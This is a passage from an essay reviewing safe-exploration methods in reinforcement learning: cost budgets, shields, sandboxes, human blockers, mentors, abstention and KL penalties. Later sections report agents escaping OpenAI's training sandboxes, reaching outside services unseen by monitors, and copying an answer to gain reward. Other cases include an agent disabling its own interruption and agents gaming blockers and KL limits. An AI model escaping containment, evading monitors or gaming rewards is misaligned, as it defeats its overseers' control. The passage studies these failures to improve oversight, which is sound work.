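As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on robots that navigate by camera, replacing the original model with a group of neural networks. ActSafe broke the limits much less than the other methods, but violations didn't count during its first 200,000 steps, which it used to collect data. As and colleagues compare this stage, which made up less than 5% of the data, to practice under supervision. The agent was still not exploring safely for a long period, and a designer would have to find somewhere harmless to run this stage.

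### Later methods with guarantees

The second step is the hardest to compute, because there are infinitely many plausible models to check. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to meet a slightly tighter budget in all of them. If at least one sample is close to the real environment, the real cost is within the original budget. When each sample has a probability q of being close, the number needed for confidence 1 − δ is

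M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q)

With q = 1% and δ = 5%, the guarantee requires 299 samples. But q shrinks exponentially as the number of state variables grows, so the number required can become enormous. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

They also drop the separate exploration phase, so the agent seeks reward from the start. Its policy must still encounter enough uncertainty to be informative, and training stops when no safe policy meets that requirement. On the pendulum task, this method learned faster than ActSafe. It stayed within the limit in every episode of both simulated tasks, while a version that used only the average model exceeded the limit in both. On a real remote-controlled race car, a neural-network version that had first learned from recorded drives also stayed within its limit in three repetitions.

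Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy, which a designer can get from a simulator or from old data. Their agent, SOOPER, checks the following condition before each action (leaving out discounting):

cost so far + worst plausible cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy < d

If the condition fails, the cautious policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the agent has spent 0.9 of a budget of 2. It may take an action after which the cautious policy would cost at most 0.8, but not one after which the cautious policy might cost 1.3.

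SOOPER practises in a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent is credited only with a low estimate of the return that policy would achieve from there. This encourages the agent to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger the handover. In five simulated tasks where the environment differed from the one used to train the cautious policy, SOOPER stayed within the limit every time. In five repetitions on a real race car, it achieved roughly twice the cautious policy's return and satisfied the constraint throughout.

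These results are fairly strong evidence that an agent can improve on real hardware without breaking its limit, provided it starts with good prior knowledge. But the limit is on expected cost. Both groups list limits that hold in particular states as future work. They also list learning without a reset after each episode, which matters because many agents outside a laboratory can't return to a starting point as a race car can.

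The strongest-sounding recent guarantee also concerns averages. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove "zero constraint violation" with high probability for agents with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. Before each episode, their algorithm chooses at random between a known safe policy and the one it is learning. With one constraint, and when the learned policy might exceed the budget, the probability of choosing the safe policy is

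ψ = (U − d)/(U − c₀)

where U is the highest plausible cost of the learned policy and c₀ is the cost of the safe one. For the delivery robot, U = 4, c₀ = 1 and d = 2, so ψ = ⅔. The robot takes the slow route two times in three and the fast route otherwise, just as before. Li and colleagues count this as zero violation even though a third of the runs cost twice the budget. Their method can also limit cost at a single step, but this too is a limit on the expected cost.

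If the agent doesn't know a safe policy, Li and colleagues can no longer guarantee zero violation. Their algorithm then has to search for one by trial and error, and they prove only that the total violation stops growing after the search.

### Keeping a margin with human judgments

For some kinds of harm nobody can supply a numerical cost. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider agents that learn from people's judgments, as many language models do. The agent should become more helpful while its expected harmlessness stays above a threshold. Let m(π) be the margin by which a policy clears the threshold. The method maximises

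J_r(π) + η log m(π)

with one such term for each threshold. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, and this creates a barrier. The pressure away from the threshold is proportional to η/m, so it is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.05 as at 0.5. The algorithm also limits the size of each update so that no margin can shrink by more than half, which means that a single update can't cross the threshold.

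Several evaluators say whether a response is acceptable, and an assumed formula converts the share who say yes into a margin. With a common formula, a 60% share gives a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a 50% share gives 0. The algorithm averages these margins over many responses and subtracts an allowance for error. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy shown to evaluators during training stays above the threshold, including those the algorithm tries only to find out which way to adjust the policy.

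In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, a Lagrangian-style method was below the threshold in 43.5% of its training rounds, while the barrier method never was in three repetitions. In a small artificial problem, the Lagrangian-style method broke a limit in about two thirds of rounds, and the barrier method never did.

The language-model test was modest, however. Chen and colleagues froze the model, trained only eight added parameters, and simulated the evaluators with other models. In each of 300 rounds, each of 256 simulated evaluators judged the safety of 1,024 responses, for a total of about 79 million judgments, far more than a company could collect from people. Greater precision would probably require many more, since in theory halving the error multiplies the leading term in the number of judgments by 256.

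### How much learning the limits cost

Stricter limits usually mean slower learning or a lower final return. In the language-model test, the Lagrangian-style method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.94. The barrier method was safer but achieved only about 64% of that gain, reaching 2.74. Part of the difference came from Lagrangian-style policies that broke the limit, but that method's safe policies alone still averaged 2.86. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward on the pendulum task than the versions that took more risks.

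In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest but had trouble learning the task at all on robot arms. Methods based on constrained policy optimization, which tries to keep each update within the limit, earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained learning but were less safe than Lagrangian methods, especially on complex robots.

The theorem from Li and colleagues suggests why a tight budget can slow learning. Their bound on the shortfall after T episodes includes a term proportional to

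1 / ((d − c₀)² √T)

Halving the gap between the budget and the safe policy's cost makes this term four times as large, and it then takes 16 times as many episodes to bring the term back to its original size. This is an upper bound, so actual learning may slow down much less.

An agent can also stay safe with little loss in task performance. In *Saute RL*, the agent whose runs almost never had any cost scored 2.81 on the task, compared with 2.96 for the unconstrained agent, a loss of about 5% that is well within the spread between runs. SOOPER's improvement on the race car also shows that an agent can learn a good deal while staying within its limit.

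The delivery robot gives up the difference between 7.33 and 6 if every run must stay within budget, and learning can't recover it. Pessimism causes a separate loss, because the agent avoids everything it can't yet show to be safe, including much that is harmless. More data or better prior knowledge reduces this second loss, which I expect to matter most early in training.

### Writing down the cost

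The main objection to all these methods is that they limit only the harm the cost signal counts, and someone has to decide what it counts. The method of As and colleagues relies on a known cost function. The agents of Li and colleagues can learn the cost function, but only from costs that something in the environment already measures. If the signal leaves out a kind of harm, an agent can cause that harm without violating any guarantee. The A2C agent that learned to disable its own interruption would have stayed within any budget that counted only collisions.

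Even a familiar harm such as a collision is hard to measure well. In an example from As and colleagues, each collision has a cost of 1, whereas Vignola and colleagues measured the kinetic energy that their car lost in collisions. Under the first measure, ten light brushes against an obstacle cost 10 and one hard crash costs 1, so an agent with a budget of 5 could crash at full speed but not brush the obstacle ten times. Under the second, the ten brushes cost almost nothing. Neither measure includes a near miss that frightens a bystander.

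One reply is that keeping cost separate from reward already helps. Wendl and colleagues argue that this prevents an agent from exploiting its reward function through harmful behaviour. They are right about harms the designer has listed, because no amount of extra reward justifies exceeding the cost budget. But the separation doesn't help with a harm the designer forgot, which would be missing from a combined reward as well.

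Asking people for judgments, as Chen and colleagues propose, deals better with harms that designers forgot to specify, since people often recognise a harm they wouldn't have thought to list. But the simulated evaluators in their test made only random errors, the kind the algorithm assumed. Real evaluators may all miss the same harm, such as a confident but wrong medical answer, and adding more evaluators who would also miss it doesn't help. The approach also suits text better than robots, because people can review a response before it reaches a user but can judge a collision only after it has happened.

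A designer can also use a crude cost that deliberately overcounts, for example by counting every moment a robot is within a metre of a person. The robot will be overcautious, but the designer doesn't have to list every way it could hurt someone. This works when harm has a measurable warning sign. Distance is an obvious one for collisions, but it is much less clear what a designer would measure to keep a language model well away from misleading someone.

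## Shields and sandboxes

Budgets and pessimism change the agent's objective. A designer can instead leave the objective unchanged and put the limit outside the learner. A shield is a component between the agent and its environment that determines which actions are permitted in each state and blocks the rest. The agent can explore freely among the permitted actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves that systems meet their specifications. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, so the shield must keep the car out of every state from which it could no longer stop, as well as blocking the last fatal move.

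### Working backwards from the waterfall

Suppose a robot works beside a river, on a grid with two rows of five cells. On the bank, it can stay, move left or right, or step down into the river. In the river, the current carries it one cell to the right at each step unless it climbs out, and the bank is low enough to climb only in columns 1 and 2. The river ends in a waterfall in column 5. The designer computes the shield as follows:

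1. Start a set U with the states to avoid, here only the waterfall.
2. Add every state in which each available action could lead into U. In column 4 of the river the robot can only drift over the waterfall, so this cell joins U.
3. Repeat until U stops growing. Column 3 of the river joins next, because it leads only to column 4. Column 2 doesn't, because the robot can still climb out there, and the bank cells don't, because the robot can stay where it is.
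4. In every state outside U, permit the actions that can't lead into U:

permitted(s) = {a : every possible result of a in s lies outside U}

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank** | All actions | All actions | All but stepping down | All but stepping down | All but stepping down |
| **River** | All actions | Climbing out only | In U | In U | Waterfall |

A cruder filter that blocked only moves straight into the waterfall would let the robot drift as far as column 4 of the river, where no action is safe.

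The calculation depends on which results are possible and ignores how likely they are. Alshiekh and colleagues model it as a game against the environment, which may always choose the worst result. In their main example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds at full flow could take the tank from 94 litres to 100. The agent still has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need that information.

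### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the agent within its specification during and after training, however slowly the agent learns. They also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and blocks only actions that, according to the shield's model of the environment, could lead to a violation.

This is much stronger than a limit on average cost. A shield that blocked the step over the edge would cut the cliff walker's chance of a fall from 72% to zero, while still letting it make random moves on 10% of its steps. The shield firmly limits what the agent can do but doesn't help the overseer much in predicting what it will do, because the agent may still take any permitted action. The overseer can also tighten a shield without retraining the agent, whereas lowering a cost budget would require retraining.

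The guarantee holds only if the model allows for everything the real environment can do. If the designer of the river shield wrongly believes that the robot can climb out in column 3, the shield will let the robot drift there, and the robot will go over the waterfall without having taken a forbidden action. Alshiekh and colleagues make this condition explicit in their game. The shield wins if the environment does something the model excludes, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model.

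Errors in the other direction are less serious. If the designer believes that the robot can climb out only in column 1, the shield keeps it out of column 2 unnecessarily, but the robot stays safe. A designer who is unsure should therefore include too many possible results rather than too few. Including far too many can leave the robot with no permitted actions, for example if every action has a tiny chance of ending in disaster. Researchers have responded with shields that limit the probability of harm, the subject of *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026). *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns shields that learn their model. This makes the designer's job easier, but it again requires a safe way to get data about fatal actions.

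### Keeping the safety rule apart from exploration

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, assume that the designer already has a rule for which actions are permitted, and work out how a learner should operate alongside it. Their learner seeks reward with no constraint at all. A separate component, the Guardian, checks each action a that the learner proposes and carries out the nearest permitted one:

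executed action = the permitted a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖²

If the proposed action is permitted, it goes through unchanged. The "nearest" permitted action has a clear meaning for a steering angle, but much less so for a software command.

The Guardian also changes how the learner values states. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum estimated value over all actions, including those the Guardian forbids. If a forbidden action has an estimated value of 50 and the best permitted one has a value of 20, the learner would keep moving towards a reward it can't collect. Cai and colleagues take the maximum over permitted actions only, which gives 20, and prove that repeated updates of this kind still converge.

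The system played 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps in each. Its mean score was 3.02, on a scale where 1 is human performance, compared with 2.69 for the best of the other methods. The medians were almost the same, at 1.25 and 1.23. Removing the Guardian lowered the score in all six games used for that comparison, for example from 286 to 172 in *Amidar*. Keeping the Guardian but dropping the change to the value estimates also lowered all six scores. The system explored more widely than the other safety methods in the comparison, and nearly as widely as a learner with no guard. These results suggest that an outside limit doesn't have to make an agent explore much less or learn slowly.

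The evidence on safety is harder to interpret. In the game *Seaquest*, the median time to a first violation was 9,634 steps with the Guardian and 4,156 with the next best method. A correct filter applied to every action would prevent all violations, so either the test ran the agent without the filter or it counted violations that the filter's rule missed. Safety rules are also easy to write for Atari games, because the programmers have already defined what counts as losing a life.

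### What a shielded agent doesn't learn

The Guardian stores only the executed action in the learner's memory. Cai and colleagues present this "sanitized" record as an advantage, because the learner is never exposed to unsafe actions or their consequences. But it also leaves the learner with no evidence about what those actions would do.

Suppose the river robot is on the bank in column 4 and tries to step down, but the shield makes it stay put. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to score the blocked attempt. One is to give it the reward for the action that replaced it. The robot then learns to value stepping down exactly as much as staying, so it might well step into the river if someone switched off the shield.

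The other is to penalise the attempt. This teaches the robot that stepping down is bad in column 4, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. Under both schemes, the shield has to stay on after training. A shield can also give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. The agent then never tries the others, so a method that keeps a separate estimate for each action never updates the estimates for those actions.

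A long record of safe behaviour behind a shield is therefore evidence about the agent and the shield together. An overseer can infer little from it about how the agent would behave without the shield, or with a shield that has a gap. The same is true when a person, rather than a shield, blocks unsafe actions.

### Sandboxes for language-model agents

An agent that writes and runs its own code has too many possible actions for anyone to list the permitted ones in each state, so developers usually limit its environment instead. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent can, for example, search a stored copy of the web but not the live internet. The agent may try anything inside the sandbox, which should prevent any effect outside it. As with a shield, safety during training doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. But a shield is computed from an explicit model,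 while the builders of a sandbox usually have to think of the ways out themselves and close each one.

OpenAI relied on a sandbox of this kind for a training run in which an agent was trying to identify someone from clues connected with a blog post. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent looked for other ways to search. On 20 September 2026, a network restriction failed and the agent reached a public chatbot service on the live internet.

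Developers set out their reasons for trusting such controls in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's incident report gives two assumptions behind its own safety case:

1. The model could not reach the live internet.
2. Monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

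The first assumption was false, and although the second held on 20 September, the response was slow. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which summarises OpenAI's report, the monitoring system raised the alarm about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours.

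This was well outside a rule OpenAI had announced in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm, or the flagged process would stop immediately. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing the magazine *Fortune*, reports that the automatic stop didn't work and that engineers had to end the run by hand. If that second-hand account is right, the overseers had good warning of trouble but, for a while, no working way to act on it.

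The second assumption also failed in other cases. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found more agents that had reached outside services, and that the monitoring system had underrated the severity of some of them. Sometimes the system treated an agent's failure to find what it was looking for as a sign that the agent hadn't got out, even though its requests had left the sandbox. In a separate incident on 18 June, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal, and OpenAI didn't identify this until 11 August.

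### A correct penalty and an incomplete model

OpenAI stated that the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour in September. But in an earlier training run, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), some agents received positive rewards after using unintended methods. One agent, asked to recreate a program, exploited a weakness to access the original, copied the answer and was credited with success.

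Correcting the reward removes that encouragement, but a penalty comes only after the act, as with the cleaning robot and the outlet. If penalties reduce escape attempts to one in 100,000 episodes, a million episodes will still contain about ten, and a single attempt may succeed if the sandbox has a gap.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to train the model involved any further. It then added two independent layers of blocking, either of which should be enough to prevent the kind of access the agent had gained. If each layer failed 1% of the time, independently, both would fail only once in 10,000 attempts. But this calculation treats failures as random, whereas an agent may keep looking for a way out, and a weakness shared by both layers would make the true figure much higher.

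During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company acknowledged that the agents had escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

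OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It no longer allowed internet access during this training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

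It would be a mistake to conclude from this that outside limits don't work. Both a shield and a sandbox offer a conditional guarantee:

if the model covers everything the agent can do, the agent stays within the limit

The agent got out, so the model was incomplete. The guarantee could still be true, just as the river shield's proof remains valid when the designer is wrong about where the robot can climb. The incident is therefore not evidence that a shield with a correct model fails.

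The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which many of OpenAI's agents took part, is evidence that a correct model of the environment is hard to get for an agent that can write code. OpenAI's timeline of the break-in records an agent gaining unintended internet access as early as 26 May. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. A gap remained in September, and the next round of testing found more. The designers of a water tank can list everything its level and valve might do, but nobody has a comparable list for a large network of software, much of it written by other people.

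Barring internet access shortens the list. But the September environment should already have been offline, so the new rule helps only as far as it is enforced. An agent trained offline also can't learn from experience how to behave on the live internet, and if its developer later gives it access, its first mistakes there will affect real websites.

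## Asking for help, abstaining and staying close to a trusted policy

A shield needs a model of everything its environment can do, and a sandbox's builders must anticipate every way out. When neither is possible, a designer can rely on someone who already behaves safely. A person can block the agent's mistakes or answer its questions, the agent can refrain from acting when a situation is unfamiliar, or a penalty can keep it close to a trusted policy.

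### A person who blocks mistakes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) placed a person between a learning agent and three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, the person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently. The researchers set its threshold so that it would ideally block every catastrophic action, even though it would also block some harmless ones.

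In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The agents learned to play both games well without causing any catastrophes, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them.

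Road Runner was harder partly because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where points were easier to get. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote. The Blocker failed to stop this because its training data contained nothing like it. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An overseer relying on the early record would have badly underestimated the later death rate. The Pong Blocker was much more robust and stopped every catastrophe, even for an agent trained to cause them.

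Agents that were penalised for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them never stopped causing catastrophes. In a trained Pong agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3, and the agent stopped attempting such actions only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things.

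They also estimate how much human labour the method needs:

oversight time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that started out this careful would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, a person would need at least a year to see the agent reach every ledge it could fall from. The method therefore suits dangers that are frequent and easy to recognise. The dangers must also be avoidable at the last moment, as all three catastrophes in these tests were.

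Later methods have reduced this burden only partly. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, human-in-the-loop systems still generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and work out the correction. Its method gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a backstop. This saves the operator's attention, but the second agent can have blind spots, as the Blocker did.

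### A mentor the agent can ask

If the agent decides when it needs help, the person no longer has to watch it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that does this. At each step:

1. It updates the probability it gives to each possible world.
2. It collects the most probable worlds until they cover a share b of its belief, for example 95%.
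3. It finds the policy with the best worst-case return across those worlds.
4. It estimates the mentor's return, using a world and a model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs. If this exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case return is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event X that has never happened:

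P(agent never causes X for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − b)/(c · w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world. The proof uses a second world that is identical until X happens and gives zero reward from then on, and c is that world's initial probability divided by w. The agent observes the same things in both worlds before X, so their relative probability stays the same until X happens. If b is high enough to include the second world, every plan that leads to X has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or ask the mentor. If c and w are both 0.01, setting b to 0.99999 gives at least a 90% chance that the agent never causes X on its own.

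The designer never has to describe X, so the theorem covers harms that would be missing from any cost budget. It also gives an overseer a bound that holds for the agent's whole lifetime. However, the agent is just as cautious about harmless novelties, and the protection ends the first time the mentor causes X.

The theorem also requires that the true world be among those the agent considers, and that X be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. A computer could run the agent only with very simple sets of worlds, and the performance results don't establish how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

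A pessimistic agent may not behave like its mentor either. Suppose choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that, however pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. The agent therefore gets more reward than the mentor on average, but an overseer who predicted its choices from the mentor's would underestimate how often it chooses heads.

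### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give an algorithm that doesn't need probabilities for whole worlds. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance is the product over all rounds:

regret = product of the mentor's chances − product of the agent's chances

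Small risks compound in a product, as they did on the walk beside the cliff.

The agent never observes these chances and learns only by seeing what the mentor does. It therefore needs some reason to think that an answer in one situation applies in another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

safety lost by using the mentor's answer for x′ in situation x ≤ L × distance between x and x′

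This resembles the smoothness assumption for vehicles, but distance can be measured in any representation of the situation where the inequality holds. The agent doesn't need to know L.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can't be safe in general unless it keeps asking the mentor for help. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer. If the agent's questions become rare, it never asks about most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but together they make catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

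The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. In one version of the theorem, the situations must also be spread out rather than concentrated on a few difficult cases. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have chosen a different action. Otherwise, it picks a policy according to the weights, which keeps mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each mistake, the agent takes the policy's proposed action only if the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not.

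As the number of rounds, T, grows, the agent's total regret approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks. But the second decline can be very slow. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on that share is proportional to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds when n is 1, and more than 4 trillion times as many when n is 10. The agent may ask less often than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't promise an overseer much free time in a complicated setting.

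The guarantee also depends on how careful the mentor is, since an agent that matches a reckless mentor has no regret. The comparison evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so the agent isn't penalized for steering itself into situations the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues left open a fuller version of the problem, in which the agent has one attempt, can't undo its actions and must also earn a high reward.

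### Doing nothing

A mentor may be unavailable, or there may be too many agents for people to supervise. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe option. In each round, the agent can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit, which means running a policy it learned earlier. Committing gives a reward of at most 1 but can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

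The earlier policy must earn a positive reward in at least one thoroughly familiar situation. The reward from committing may change with distance from that situation at a rate of at most L. Situations must come independently from one fixed distribution. Abstaining must always be possible and harmless, though abstaining teaches the agent nothing about what committing would have done.

The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with radius ln T, and divides it into small cells. Outside the region, the agent always abstains. Inside, it commits unless

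average reward in this cell + margin for limited data + possible variation within the cell < 0

Suppose the average is −0.5 and the possible variation is 0.1. After a few tries, the margin might be 0.6, so the sum is 0.2 and the agent commits again despite its losses. Once more data reduce the margin to 0.3, the sum is −0.1 and the agent abstains in that cell from then on. The agent therefore takes risks quite freely inside the region, and its caution comes almost entirely from where the boundary is set.

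Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per round approaches zero. They also prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can't help when every situation is far from the familiar one, because the agent has no safe place to learn.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it concerns total reward. The trusted radius is 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million, so with L = 1 the agent may risk a single loss of about 7 or 14, respectively. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any particular error stops counting as catastrophic if T is large enough. The agent facing two doors had the same problem, since a long enough future made a coin toss look better than staying outside.

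Abstention makes an agent easier to predict, because an overseer who knows the boundary beyond which it abstains knows that it will do nothing there. Nobody has to monitor the agent while it works, but someone has to check beforehand that doing nothing is safe, and someone may have to do the tasks it declines.

### A penalty for departing from a base policy

Developers of language models usually start from a base model, trained to predict human text, and penalise the agent for departing from it. The standard measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

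KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the base policy, and the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the agent always takes an action that the base takes 1% of the time, the sum has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. An action that the base takes once in a million times would cost 13.8 nats, and one that it never takes would cost infinitely many.

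Training then maximises

E[R] − κ · KL(π‖π₀)

where R is the reward and κ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective:

π*(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/κ)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets training with a KL penalty as updating on evidence, with the base policy as the prior belief. Suppose the base policy gives a certain reply 1% of the time, and that reply earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With a penalty weight κ of 1, the trained agent gives that reply 2.7% of the time. This rises to 60% at κ = 0.2 and 99.6% at κ = 0.1. For a given κ, the agent moves further from the base policy when doing so earns more reward.

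A designer can instead set a fixed budget for a whole conversation. This limits how often the agent can do things the base rarely does, but the limit is fairly weak. An agent that does something half the time, when the base does it once in a billion conversations, uses only 9.7 nats.

### When the base only predicts the people it imitates

The policy an agent is kept close to is usually a learned imitation of people the designer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such an imitation may not keep the agent close to how those people would act.

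Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the base gives it a probability of 0.5% because it has too little data to rule the action out. The base still imitates the people very well by the usual measure, with KL(people‖base) at 0.005 nats. An agent identical to the base receives no penalty. Yet KL(agent‖people) is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that the people never take.

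A capable agent could make this much worse by looking for such gaps. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that gives some probability to every computable account of how people behave, and more to simpler accounts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. For any account of the demonstrators, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then has them pursue reward by any means.
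2. No data from before the event can distinguish the two accounts.
3. The second account needs extra program code to describe the event, the reward and the switch. If this takes k bits, the predictor gives the second account at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability of the first.
4. After the event, the agent can therefore adopt the reward-seeking policy for a one-off cost of about 0.69k nats, however long it continues.

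If k were only 20, the penalty would be about 14 nats. More training data helps very little, because new situations that are simple to describe keep arising. Similar uncertainty protects Cohen and Hutter's agent, which avoids X because it can't rule out that the world will turn bad afterwards. Here, the predictor can't rule out that people will behave badly after X, and this uncertainty allows the agent to behave badly too.

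The argument matters only if the reward is flawed enough that earning nearly the maximum is dangerous, and if the agent is clever enough to find the policy. The theorem describes an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real model.

### The silent teacher

In the experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by the language model Mixtral, which was also the base policy. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another model. A fixed penalty for diverging from the base policy either had little effect once the agent found a good strategy or stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore strictly limited the total divergence to 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

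With a budget of 20 nats for diverging from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies scored 0.5 because they counted as neutral. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, and after that the base model also predicted silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less reliably. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a low average penalty per token provides little reassurance.

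Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and judged the base model more complex or unpredictable in 96%. Training had made the agent easier to predict for anyone who had seen it act, but an overseer who knew only the base model would probably not have expected the agent to stay silent.

A policy limited to 10 nats can always do something that the base does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student, and conclude that the agent had moved further from people than from the base. This is reasonable, but nobody measured how often such transcripts occur in the training data. The experiment shows fairly clearly that an agent can exploit a simple pattern within a tight limit. It doesn't show that the pattern leads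 to catastrophe or test the claim that nearly optimal policies are generally simple.

The replies so far are informal. In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suspected that strange behaviour with a low penalty would still look strange in a high-level summary, which might help catch it, but said this needed testing. In another thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a contributor thought that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. The silent teacher only partly fits this view, since the penalty didn't keep the teacher talking.

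### A base that leaves room for doubt

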